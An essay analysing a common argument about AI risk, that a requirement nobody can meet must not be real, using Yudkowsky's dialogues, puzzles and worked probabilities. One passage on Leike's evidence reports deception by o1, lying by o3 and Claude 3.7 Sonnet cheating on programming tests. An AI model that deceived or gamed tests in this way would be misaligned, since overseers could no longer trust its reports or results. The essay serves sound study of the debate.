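# "It needs X, nobody knows X, so it must not need X": judging a common argument about AI risk

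## What the argument is and how to recognise it

The unmet-requirement argument is a reply to the claim that a problem can't be solved without X. The person replying says that nobody knows how to do X, and concludes that X can't really be necessary or that the problem can't be real. The pattern has no settled name, so this label is just for convenience.

The argument looks silly when applied to an airport gate. Suppose a traveller learns that her gate closes at six, but she can't get there before half past. She concludes that the gate must really stay open until seven. Hardly anyone reasons this way about a gate, if only because they would soon arrive and find it closed.

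The AI version of the argument sounds more reasonable. One person says that an AI system much smarter than people would need the right goals before anyone switched it on, because afterwards it could stop people from correcting it. Another replies that nobody knows how to reliably give it those goals. Suppose that's true. The suspect step is to conclude that, since nobody can do it, safety can't depend on it, and there must be some more ordinary way for things to turn out all right.

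A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when it could act otherwise. A condition is necessary for a result if the result can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, since the battery may be flat.

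A requirement claim is the claim that a problem can't be solved without X, which leaves open whether X would be enough. Someone who says that a superintelligence must be aligned isn't claiming that alignment would prevent every disaster, so "you could align it and still have a disaster" doesn't refute them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he makes a requirement claim of this kind. He thinks that nobody will survive without alignment and that alignment is currently too difficult, but he says it is not impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple methods that work. So somebody can believe that nobody yet knows how to do X without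 believing that X is impossible.

### Amber and Coral

A dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, has a character who keeps sliding towards the argument. Amber has invested in a company with a hundred million dollars to build merchant drones, which would fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling things at prices that a machine-learning program works out. Coral knows computer security. Her view is that a system this new, with thieves probing it for any odd behaviour they can exploit, needs somebody with a "security mindset" at the top of the company, as a cofounder at least. (The security mindset is a talent for spotting the shaky assumptions in one's own story about why a system is safe. Most careful engineers have only what Coral calls ordinary paranoia, and block the attacks they can picture.)

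Mr. Topaz, who runs the company, doesn't qualify. When Amber worried that somebody could fool the drones into giving out money, he told her that of course the company wouldn't program them to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that if those countries need secure drones, they need them from a project that Mr. Topaz doesn't lead. Amber protests that this seems "very hard to arrange". Coral answers that she can't see how that contradicts her.

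She's right. Coral has said what will happen if nobody replaces Mr. Topaz, and Amber has said how much trouble it would be to replace him. These claims are compatible, and in the story both are true. To contradict Coral, Amber would have to say that Mr. Topaz might make the drones secure after all, that some other arrangement would protect the money, or that it wouldn't much matter if thieves got in.

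Coral even offers Amber an objection of this last sort. She asks whether the drones carry so little cash that the company could repay every customer if it lost a whole day's goods, and whether someone checks paper receipts daily, so that a theft would show up before it was too late. If so, the company might get by with patching holes as thieves found them. Amber says no. Amber also wonders whether careful projects might work so cleanly that they reach the market before careless ones. Coral finds this weak, because anyone can take a fast careful method, remove the care and go faster still. But it is at least the right kind of objection, because it concerns how people make software rather than how inconvenient the answer would be.

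Later Coral adds that an adviser appointed by the investors won't be enough either. Amber interrupts to call this an "unreasonably difficult requirement", and asks whether Coral can back down on it a little.

The word "requirement" has changed its meaning here. When a landlord requires two months' deposit, it makes sense to tell him that his demand is unreasonable, because he can drop it. Coral, by contrast, is reporting, rightly or wrongly, what it takes to keep thieves out of the drones. Backing down would change her report but not what the thieves do.

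A similar but fair question is whether the requirement is set too high. Coral wants three experienced security professionals working full-time on a secure operating system, her comparison case, and she ought to have an answer if someone asks whether two would be enough. But Amber asks for something less because the full requirement is hard to meet, without suggesting that less would work.

Asking Coral to back down "a little" also takes it for granted that a partial measure buys a useful amount of safety. Amber has already said that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot, and Coral has answered her in odds. Say the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against, and some very tactful advice to Mr. Topaz improves them fivefold. They are now 200,000 to 1 against, which moves the probability of success from about 0.0001% to about 0.0005%. Take a project with a 15% chance instead.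 Its odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18 to 1 in favour; five times that is 0.88 to 1, and the probability is 0.88/1.88, or about 47%. The same help is worth next to nothing to one project and a great deal to the other. (The million is Coral's guess, and everything in her answer hangs on it.)

Yudkowsky wrote both parts and gave Amber few good replies, so the dialogue is no evidence that making AI safe has any particular requirement. Coral could also be wrong about the drones. She might be overestimating the thieves or underestimating what a good adviser can do. But Amber can't show that by pointing out how hard Coral's advice would be to follow.

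### Where people take it

Amber draws no conclusion from either complaint when she makes it, though she later wonders whether to assume that Coral is wrong, since otherwise she is unlikely to win. The argument often starts this way in conversation. The speaker says "but nobody can do that" and leaves the listener to infer the conclusion. Sometimes the speaker has no conclusion in mind and is only complaining. Asking "and so?" helps, because speakers who do draw a conclusion don't all draw the same one.

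Some people conclude that X is unnecessary. They may accept that the danger is real, but they think something easier will deal with it. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, watched people do this with a puzzle game and described it in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024). Players normally learn the game by moving things around, but Raemon told three junior alignment researchers to write out a complete plan before touching anything, with a probability for each step. Each of them looked at a level for a while and said it was basically impossible unless something was true that they wouldn't normally have believed. They then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and gave it about 70% too. That plan also failed, and they did the same thing a third time.

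All nine predictions were wrong. If each had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 times.

This was an informal exercise with three people, and a later group that included more experienced researchers did better, with one of them getting the plan right at the first attempt. But the players had an advantage that nobody has with superintelligence, because a designer had made sure the level had a solution. The first three were right to believe there was a way through, but wrong every time to assume it had to be the one they had just thought of.

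A bolder conclusion is that the danger isn't real. Explicit objections to this go back at least to 2006, when Yudkowsky was drafting the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that if we can't make progress on Friendly AI (roughly what people now call aligned AI) because we aren't prepared, "this does not mean we do not need Friendly AI". People's inability to manage a risk doesn't guarantee that it will go away.

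His comparison is with a tenth-century peasant who has tuberculosis. The peasant needed an effective drug, and the first one was about a thousand years away, but that didn't make the disease any milder. Similarly, the mice in Aesop's fable, which Yudkowsky takes up in *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), can't find anyone to hang a bell on the cat, but they don't conclude that there is no cat. The point is simple enough that somebody probably made it before 2006.

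The argument can also conclude that whoever demands X is being unreasonable. Yudkowsky has evidently met this version, because he stresses in *AGI Ruin* how little he is asking for. He would accept a powerful AI system that did one decisive piece of superhuman engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He says that anyone who thinks he wants something stricter has misread him.

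That reply answers only one version of the charge. Someone might complain that Yudkowsky is asking for more than survival takes, such as a mathematical proof of safety where a decent chance would do. This is a real objection, and a lower standard answers it. Someone else might complain that he is asking for more than anyone can deliver. A lower standard doesn't answer that, since Yudkowsky thinks even the low one is out of reach. But this complaint doesn't count against his claim, which already includes the idea that nobody can deliver what survival takes.

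Yudkowsky is attacking the argument when he describes it, and he doesn't quote a named opponent who makes it. Critics tend to report the weakest version of what they have heard. So a reader who meets the argument second-hand should check that the person accused of making it really reasons this way, and doesn't have a better reason for thinking X is unnecessary.

### Telling it from its neighbours

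One way to recognise the argument is to ask whether the speaker would still say that X is unnecessary, or that there is no danger, if someone found an easy and reliable way to do X tomorrow. If a helicopter landed in the traveller's garden, she would stop insisting that the gate stays open until seven and would leave at once for a gate that closes at six, because her belief about the gate depended on her transport. A speaker who would change their mind in this way is making the unmet-requirement argument, which uses the difficulty of X to support a conclusion about something else.

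By this check, many people who dismiss the danger aren't making the unmet-requirement argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who tell them that their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. They think the case for doom lacks evidence, and that the people making it haven't said what would count against it. Whether or not they are right, an easy method of alignment wouldn't supply that evidence, so their complaint would stand. Answering them requires producing evidence and predictions rather than criticising the unmet-requirement argument.

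Anyone who says that a different method would do the job, and can describe it, also passes the check. They are disputing the requirement claim directly, as they should, and the discussion can turn to whether the method works.

People more easily confuse the argument with advice about timing. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky discusses an objector who grants that Friendly AI is an important problem but thinks that anyone who tackles it now will fail or produce something worse than nothing. He takes this objection seriously and gives some reasons for it. If a foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he says, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the result would mostly be false solutions. He also thinks that people would need years of full-time training before they could contribute much. He concludes that a field in this condition should get out of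 it as fast as possible, and he wants some funding for the work, though nothing like a Manhattan Project.

His objector concluded that it was better to wait. The two disagree about what to do next, but neither says that the problem has gone away. "Nobody can do this yet, so put the money elsewhere for now" may be good advice. It becomes the unmet-requirement argument when somebody adds "and so we can't really need it". That conclusion follows only with the further premise that the problem has a solution within reach.

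Showing that someone has made this argument doesn't prove that X is necessary. The traveller's reasoning about the gate is invalid, but the gate might still stay open until seven, and she would have to ring the airline to find out.

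## The missing premise, in logic and in numbers

The traveller who decides that her gate stays open until seven has assumed, without saying so, that she is going to catch her plane. The unmet-requirement argument contains the same hidden assumption. If solving a problem takes X, and nobody can get X, the obvious conclusion is that nobody will solve the problem. To conclude instead that it doesn't take X, the speaker has to add that the problem is solvable. With that step put in, the argument runs:

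1. If solving the problem takes X, and nobody can get X in time, then nobody can solve the problem in time.
2. Somebody can solve the problem in time.
3. So either solving it doesn't take X, or somebody can get X in time.
4. Nobody can get X in time.
5. So solving the problem doesn't take X.

This argument is valid, meaning that if lines 1, 2 and 4 are true, line 5 must be too. Line 1 is little more than a definition, and line 4 is the complaint that started the conversation. Line 2 is the solvability premise. People seldom state it, but line 5 doesn't follow without it.

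In homework, the premise is true and the reasoning is good. Suppose a student has to find the length of one side of a triangle, and every method she knows uses an angle she can't work out. It's sensible for her to conclude that there is a method that doesn't use the angle and to look for it, because teachers rarely set questions that have no answer. The designer of a puzzle game also assures players that there is an answer, so Raemon's junior researchers were justified in accepting line 2, though they had ruled out far fewer alternatives than they thought.

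Outside the classroom, nobody gives this assurance. Greek geometers wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compasses. This sounds like a homework problem, and people worked on it for about two thousand years. Anyone in that time who concluded that there must be some other method, since all the known ones had failed, was making the student's inference without a teacher's assurance that a solution existed. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that there is no such construction.

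Some shorthand will help from here on. A bypass is a workable solution that does without X. Let N stand for "no bypass is within reach", K for "somebody can get X in time", and S for "the problem is solvable in time". S is true if K is true or N is false. (This assumes that X would be enough once somebody had it. Often it wouldn't be, so the definition is generous to S.)

N, S and the denial of K can't all be true, so anyone who accepts two of them has to reject the third. A pessimist who is sure that there is no bypass and that nobody will get X rejects S. Someone making the unmet-requirement argument keeps S and rejects N. A researcher might instead keep both S and N and conclude that X must be obtainable, so work on it is bound to succeed eventually. All three arguments are valid, and you can't choose between them by logic alone.

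The researcher's version shows that people who dismiss the danger aren't the only ones who assume the problem is solvable. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy complains that all research on controlling highly capable AI makes this assumption, and that nobody has rigorously established it. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they spend money on it.

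Yampolskiy goes on to argue that this problem is unsolvable. He thinks people might make AI safer but never 100% safe, and where extinction is possible, he counts anything short of that as failure. Yudkowsky would settle for far less, so a system could pass his test and fail Yampolskiy's. Before anyone argues about S, then, they should say which problem they mean. Otherwise, someone might hear that perfect safety requires a mathematical proof, feel sure that people can survive without one, and conclude that perfect safety doesn't require a proof. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument takes N from one problem and S from another.

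### From "nobody knows how" to "nobody will know in time"

Line 4 is about the future, but the evidence for it is usually about the present. The speaker moves from "nobody knows how to do X now" to "nobody can do X in time", often without noticing.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved the thing impossible from stated assumptions, as Lindemann did for squaring the circle, or "I can't see any way to do that". He realised that he had always used the word in the second sense. Most remarks about how hopeless alignment is are also of the second kind, so their weight depends on who has looked for a way, how hard they looked, and how much time is left.

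Yudkowsky also says that it is an enormously strong claim that something can't be done at all, because it covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and one success refutes it. His examples include flying machines and useful energy from nuclear reactions. The same warning applies to N, which covers every way of managing without X. So someone who says X is required and someone who says X is hopeless are both making sweeping negative claims, and neither can support one just by saying they have run out of ideas.

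A deadline makes both claims easier to defend. To show that nobody will get X within five years, you don't have to rule out a method that takes fifty. In *On AGI Ruin*, a commentary on Yudkowsky's list, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that, according to the case for doom, once one group can build an AI system capable of destroying the world, other groups will soon be able to as well. People would then have to get alignment right both quickly and on the first try. He finds it plausible, but is not confident, that this combination could make a very hard but "potentially solvable problem all but impossible". Showing that alignment is possible in principle, which Yudkowsky already grants, is not enough to establish line 2.

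If a careful speaker says only that nobody knows how to do X yet, line 5 doesn't follow, even if the problem is certainly solvable. The argument gets only as far as line 3, which leaves open the possibility that somebody will learn how to do X. That possibility is a reason to keep working on the problem.

### Arguments that resemble it

To appeal to consequences is to reject a claim because it would be terrible if true. In an example from MIRI's dialogue, Coral estimates that a secure version of the drones would take at least two years or 50% longer to build than a careless one, whichever is less. Amber remarks that the story is heading in a worrying direction. Coral answers that robust systems take longer to build even when it would be "really, extraordinarily bad" if they did.

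Someone who makes the unmet-requirement argument might have a good reason to think the problem is solvable. But if their reason is that everyone would die otherwise, they are making an appeal to consequences, because they are using the bad outcome as evidence for line 2.

The principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers associate with Kant, holds that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Applied to AI, it might mean that if no company can align a superintelligence, no company has a duty to align one. This may well be right, but it doesn't affect the requirement claim, which isn't about duties. A ship carrying two thousand people needs two thousand lifeboat places if everyone is to get off. If there are only a thousand, a captain in mid-ocean can't be blamed for failing to produce the rest, but a thousand people still have no place. The principle might even allow us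 to blame whoever let the ship sail, since they could have kept it in port. Similarly, a company that can't align a superintelligence can still refrain from building one, so it may have a duty to do that.

The unmet-requirement argument is a case of *modus tollens*, the valid pattern "if A then B; not B; so not A", so its form can't be what is wrong with it. Suppose a doctor says that nobody recovers from a certain infection without a certain drug, and then a patient who never took the drug recovers. The same reasoning as in lines 1 to 5 shows that the drug wasn't necessary. The difference is that line 2 is an observation in this case, because somebody watched the patient get better.

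It is often right to reject a premise because of what it implies, even when you can't say what is wrong with it. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, discusses the philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by pointing to his own hand. He was surer of the hand than of anything in their arguments. The essay also describes a comparison by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which someone faces very convincing evidence that she committed a crime but remembers that she didn't. She is entitled to conclude that something is wrong with the evidence. Plantinga used the comparison to defend religious faith against scientific objections. The essay warns that this kind of reasoning can be used to justify fanaticism, since anyone can claim to be sure.

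The accused woman is entitled to her conclusion because her memory gives her knowledge independent of the prosecution's case. Someone who rejects a claim that something is required, on the grounds that the problem must be solvable, also needs independent knowledge that it is solvable. Memory can't provide it, because no one has lived through the arrival of superintelligence.

Even with such a source, Amber would still need to find a mistake in Coral's reasons for wanting a security expert in charge, and she never does. In a passage that the essay quotes, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means finding the step that fails. Amber at best counters Coral's argument. Drescher thinks that people who only counter each other can keep repeating their arguments indefinitely, and this seems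 to happen when one side keeps explaining why X is necessary and the other keeps answering that there must be a way.

The last related argument starts from ignorance in general. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander replies by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they wouldn't find that reassuring. You could list a hundred things the aliens might want, including to kill us, and give that a 1% chance, but only by pretending that everything on the list was equally likely.

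(Cowen's passage contains a better point than Alexander's summary of it. He says that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which things could hold together, so people who argue about the distant future for long enough will talk themselves into gloom. If so, we should trust such arguments less. That is a reason to move a probability somewhat, and Alexander is right that Cowen never says how far.)

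The two mistakes differ in how much the speaker claims to know. Someone who commits the safe uncertainty fallacy claims to know nothing about the danger, while someone who makes the unmet-requirement argument is confident that X is out of reach and that the problem is solvable, and draws a definite conclusion from those two beliefs.

### What the numbers do

The figures below are invented, and readers can put in their own. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that no bypass is within reach, so P(N) = 0.6. You think there is an even chance that somebody can get X in time, so P(K) = 0.5. Suppose also that N and K are independent, meaning that learning about one tells you nothing about the other. The problem is unsolvable only if there is no bypass and nobody gets X, so:

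P(S) = 1 − P(N) × (1 − P(K)) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

Then you find out that X is much harder than you thought, and cut P(K) to 0.1:

P(S) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46

P(N) is still 0.6. The bad news about X has made you less hopeful about the problem and has left your opinion of the requirement where it was. It helps to see all four possibilities:

| | Solvable? | If P(K) = 0.5 | If P(K) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
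| No bypass, and X obtainable | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| No bypass, and X unobtainable | no | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| A bypass, and X obtainable | yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| A bypass, and X unobtainable | yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Now suppose that somebody who can't be wrong tells you the problem is solvable. You cross out the second row and see how much of what remains has no bypass in it. For the easier X:

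P(N given S) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

And for the harder one:

P(N given S) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.36) = 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13

So when a solution is guaranteed to exist, the harder X looks, the more likely it is that the solution doesn't need X. The student reasoned this way about her triangle, and the arithmetic supports her.

The guarantee needs a justification, because it raises P(S) from 0.70 to 1 with the easier X and from 0.46 to 1 with the harder one. A speaker who explains how hopeless X is lowers P(S), but then acts as if it were still 1.

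A guarantee also makes X look more obtainable. With the harder X, P(K) rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.46, or 0.22. When the case for N is strong, this becomes the larger effect. Suppose P(N) is 0.95 and P(K) is 0.1, so that P(S) is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. Given a guarantee, P(N) falls to 0.095 / 0.145, or 0.66, while P(K) rises to 0.1 / 0.145, or 0.69. Someone who started with these estimates and learned for certain that the problem was solvable should think people will probably manage X.

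Real evidence is weaker than a guarantee. Suppose you come across something that is three times as likely to turn up if the problem is solvable as if it isn't, and that doesn't favour any particular kind of solution. Go back to the last column of the table, where P(K) = 0.1, and multiply the solvable rows by three. They become 0.18, 0.12 and 1.08. The unsolvable row stays at 0.54, and the total is 1.92. The rows with no bypass are the first two:

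P(N given the evidence) = (0.18 + 0.54) / 1.92 = 0.72 / 1.92 = 0.375

This is a real drop from 0.6, though much smaller than the drop to 0.13. P(S) has risen from 0.46 to 1.38 / 1.92, or 0.72. You are now fairly hopeful, but you should still think there is more than a one in three chance that no bypass is within reach.

There is another kind of ignorance, which people easily mix up with ignorance of X. Suppose somebody searches for a bypass and doesn't find one, and suppose the search had a 50% chance of finding any bypass that exists. If there is no bypass, which has probability 0.6, the search is certain to fail. If there is one, which has probability 0.4, the search fails half the time, which adds 0.2. So:

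P(N given a failed search) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

With P(K) still at 0.1, P(S) falls to 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.33. Not knowing how to do X lowers P(K), and not knowing any way around X raises P(N). The unmet-requirement argument works only if something lowers P(N), and neither kind of ignorance does.

The same calculation shows why it is also a mistake to make the opposite error and call X a requirement because nobody has thought of an alternative. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding an existing bypass, its failure would raise P(N) from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.98, or about 0.61. If a few people spend an afternoon looking for a bypass and find none, that is weak evidence that X is required, however sure they feel afterwards. Ten failed searches that all looked in the same place are also weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

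### Evidence that the problem is solvable

The unmet-requirement argument would be good if someone had strong evidence for S that didn't depend on disliking the alternative. Evidence supports S only if it is more likely when the problem is solvable than when it isn't.

"We have always come through before" does badly on this test. Only survivors can say it, and it would be just as true on the day before a disaster. The risk a track record suggests also depends on which cases are counted, as two examples from Astral Codex Ten show. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everybody, which suggests a risk near 0%. There have also been, by Alexander's rough count, about a dozen occasions when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing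 between these records requires an argument about which one AI resembles, and people already disagreed about that.

Admitting total ignorance won't give you a number for S either. If you know nothing, you might set P(S) at 0.5. But you might equally set P(N) and P(K) at 0.5 each, which makes P(S) 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible in theory is making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and that some people are nice. The existence of nice people is evidence against impossibility in principle, but it hardly bears on whether researchers can build a nice superintelligence in time, because nice people would exist either way.

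Jan Leike has offered better evidence. In 2023, when he led alignment research at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours that researchers had "a real angle of attack" that they could improve step by step. He also thought that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it, so people could hand over much of that research to AI systems and check the results. If he is right about evaluation, this is a reason for hope that doesn't depend on how bad the alternative would be. But this case for S depends on whether people can check the work of a system more capable than themselves, which is a large question.

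By January 2026 Leike had results to cite. *Alignment is not solved* explains that it wasn't obvious beforehand that developers could keep language models aligned while greatly increasing reinforcement learning (training in which a system gets rewards for succeeding at tasks). On some accounts of the danger, this training is how models would come to pursue goals of their own and deceive people about it. Some early models that had a lot of it looked bad. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests, its o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests. Leike nevertheless thinks that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". The results he cites are the right kind of evidence because they could have come out differently.

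How much they count for depends on whether today's models are a guide to superintelligence. If you think current models would behave about this well whether or not the harder problem is solvable, their behaviour is little evidence about S. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but, as its title says, still considers the problem unsolved. Leike doesn't claim that current models' behaviour settles the matter either. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

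If X is alignment, there is another problem with using Leike's evidence in the unmet-requirement argument, because news that alignment is going well is evidence about K. If that news is three times as likely when K is true as when K is false, P(K) rises from 0.1 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. P(S) then rises from 0.46 to 0.55, while P(N) stays at 0.6. The problem looks more solvable because people look more likely to meet the requirement, which is no reason to conclude that they don't need to meet it.

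To lower P(N), the evidence has to support a bypass, as would a test suggesting that some arrangement keeps an unaligned system harmless. If that result were three times as likely when a workable bypass exists as when none does, P(N) would fall from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 0.33. The effect of good news on P(N) therefore depends on which way of solving the problem it supports. The calculation that gave 0.375 was for evidence that a solution exists, with no indication of what it is. Teachers and puzzle designers often provide such evidence, but it is hard to think of anyone who could provide it about superintelligence.

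Finally, S depends on what people do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, has written that political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try," he says. If that is right, part of P(K) comes from people working on X. Telling them that X can't be necessary because the problem is solvable gives them a reason to stop, and stopping would make the problem less likely to be solvable.

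### Whether people who can't do X can know that it is necessary

Another point in the argument's favor, and perhaps the best, is that experts who have no idea how to do X may not be credible when they say that nothing else will work. If they understood the problem well enough to know what every solution requires, you might expect them to have made some progress on one. On this view N and K aren't independent, and the experts' ignorance of X is a reason to doubt N.

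This is a fair point, and we can calculate its effect. Suppose that before hearing any experts you gave N a probability of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. The experts then told you that X was necessary. You thought they were three times as likely to say this if it was true as if it was false, so your odds rose to 3 to 2, which is the 0.6 we have been using. Now you discover how little they understand. If you decide they are only twice as likely to say it when it is true, your odds become 1 to 1 and P(N) is 0.5. If you decide their opinion is worthless, P(N) returns to one in three.

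You can't go below one in three just by dismissing the experts' opinions, because a worthless opinion isn't evidence for the opposite. To go lower, you would need evidence that the experts tend to err in this particular direction, perhaps because alarming claims attract funding. With P(K) at 0.1, P(S) is 1 − 0.33 × 0.9, or 0.70, which leaves a 30% chance that the problem is unsolvable in time, even after you disregard everything the experts said.

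The same doubt applies to anyone in the field who says that an easier method will do. If nobody understands the problem well enough to know that X is necessary, it isn't clear who understands it well enough to vouch for a substitute. Yudkowsky makes the related point in *Cat-Belling Problems* that people find it easier to believe they are making progress when no recognised authority can tell them a step is hard, although the lack of established knowledge, if anything, makes the step harder.

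The failure to find X could also be evidence for N, because some problems are hard whatever the approach. Suppose there is an even chance that AI safety is a hard problem, with P(N) = 0.8 and P(K) = 0.1, or an easy one, with P(N) = 0.4 and P(K) = 0.9. On average P(N) is 0.6 and P(K) is 0.5, as before. Now you learn that nobody can get X, which had a 90% chance of being true if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The probability that the problem is hard therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and P(N) becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.76. So whether ignorance of X should raise or lower your estimate of P(N) depends on whether you think a hard problem or a confused field explains it, and it could easily be some of both.

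How much the experts' ignorance counts against their claim also depends on how they reached it. A physicist can know that a spaceship drive with no exhaust would need a part that breaks the law of conservation of momentum, without knowing how to make one. Her ignorance doesn't reduce her authority, because the requirement follows from a law that applies to every part anyone could use.

The old mouse in Yudkowsky's extended version of the fable has less evidence. He points out that a mouse would need about five seconds next to the cat to fasten the bell, and that the cat kills any mouse who comes near within half a second. He knows this without knowing how to bell a cat, and presumably some mice died to establish it. But a commenter on the essay replies that the mice could build a trap that puts the bell on with no mouse present, or drug the cat's food, since the old mouse's rule is "just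 a summary of costly observations". The old mouse is right about the obstacle, but it doesn't follow that every plan must face it.

Most claims about what a safe superintelligence would take are more like the mouse's than the physicist's, so it is reasonable to ask the people who make them how they know. Pointing out that they can't do X themselves is a poor substitute, because neither the physicist nor the mouse can do X.

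## Testing whether the requirement is real

When someone explains how they know that X is necessary, it helps to go through the answer in order:

1. Say what X is, without building success into the definition.
2. Say which solutions the claim covers. It may cover all of them, or only those of a certain kind.
3. Ask what supports the claim. This could be a proof, a rule that every step of any solution obeys, a gap too wide for any likely error to close, a search that found nothing, or an expert's judgement.
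4. When somebody proposes a bypass, ask which step of it defeats the difficulty.

Whether safety requires alignment depends on what "alignment" means, which is easy to get wrong. If it means whatever makes a superintelligence safe, the requirement is true by definition and uninformative, because anything that worked would count as alignment, including good enough containment. If it means only giving the system the intended goals, containment that kept a hostile system harmless would provide safety without alignment, and the requirement claim could turn out to be false.

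### A drive with no exhaust

Yudkowsky's *Cat-Belling Problems* begins with a case where the support is about as strong as it gets. In about 1996, a man he calls Mr. L told an internet mailing list that he had designed a spaceship drive with no exhaust. A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Mr. L's drive would throw nothing out, which seems to break the law of conservation of momentum. (An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and the law says that the total for a closed system never changes.)

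Mr. L's animation showed balls running around the inside of a wheel. They sped up at the top and slowed down at the bottom, so they moved faster on the right than on the left. Faster balls press harder on the rim, so he expected the wheel to move to the right.

An example with invented numbers shows what he missed. A one-kilogram ball moves at 1 metre per second on the left and 3 on the right. The example counts only sideways momentum, with rightward as positive. All the machinery that changes the ball's momentum is fixed to the wheel, and it gets an equal push in the opposite direction.

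| Part of the circuit | Ball's sideways momentum | Push on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Top, where the ball speeds up | from +1 to +3 | −2 |
| Right side, where it turns round | from +3 to −3 | +6 |
| Bottom, where it slows down | from −3 to −1 | −2 |
| Left side, where it turns round | from −1 to +1 | −2 |
| Whole circuit | back to +1 | 0 |

Mr. L counted the two sides, which together push the wheel 4 to the right. He left out the machinery at the top and bottom, which pushes it 4 to the left.

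When somebody pointed this out, he said he already knew and had designed "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling exactly. He called these a trade secret and wouldn't show anyone the spreadsheet that supposedly proved they worked. Yudkowsky says we can be certain the spreadsheet contained a mistake without seeing it. In every row, the wheel loses whatever momentum the ball gains, so their combined momentum doesn't change. A compensator built from ordinary parts only adds more rows like these, so the total change is still zero.

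That made it fair to ask Mr. L which part broke the law. He could have answered that one part did something new to physics. Yudkowsky's example is a universe that suspends the law for spaceships painted a certain shade of green, which is very unlikely but testable. But parts that each obeyed the law couldn't break it together.

A rule like "all swans are white" gives much less support than the law of momentum. It summarises the swans people have looked at, and the next one might be black. The law of momentum applies to every push inside the machine, so it already covers any new arrangement of the same parts. When someone backs a requirement claim with a rule, it's worth checking which of these the rule resembles.

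Even the law of momentum has limits. Commenters on *Cat-Belling Problems* point out that getting from "momentum is conserved at every point" to "a ship can't shift itself along" takes an extra piece of mathematics, which is only sure to work in flat space. In the curved spacetime of general relativity it can fail, and physicists have described bodies that could move slightly by changing shape. This wouldn't have helped Mr. L, who was using ordinary mechanics, or a ship far from any large mass. But somebody who had heard only that such a drive is impossible would think the claim covered more than it does.

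### Half a second and five seconds

In Yudkowsky's version of the fable, the old mouse relies on a gap between two estimates rather than on a law of physics. A mouse survives half a second beside the cat but needs five seconds there to do the job. Both numbers are rough, but they could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If the job took only two seconds and the cat took a full second to kill the mouse, the mouse would still die. A gap of 10% would be much weaker support, since a slightly better estimate might close it.

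The young mouse replies that his plan includes a bell that rings at any angle, a collar with glow-in-the-dark paint, and a meeting to choose who will put it on. When the old mouse asks which of these overcomes the difficulty, the young mouse says the paint does, because the mice could see the collar even if the cat learned to walk too softly to ring the bell. That might help once the cat was wearing the collar, but nothing in the plan gives the chosen mouse more time to put it on.

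Meanwhile, the old mouse wonders whether the cat sleeps, where it sleeps, and whether a mouse could reach it without waking it. Any of the answers might be disappointing, but a sleeping cat might give a mouse the five seconds it needs. He has made progress because he has replaced the original difficulty with new questions that don't just restate it.

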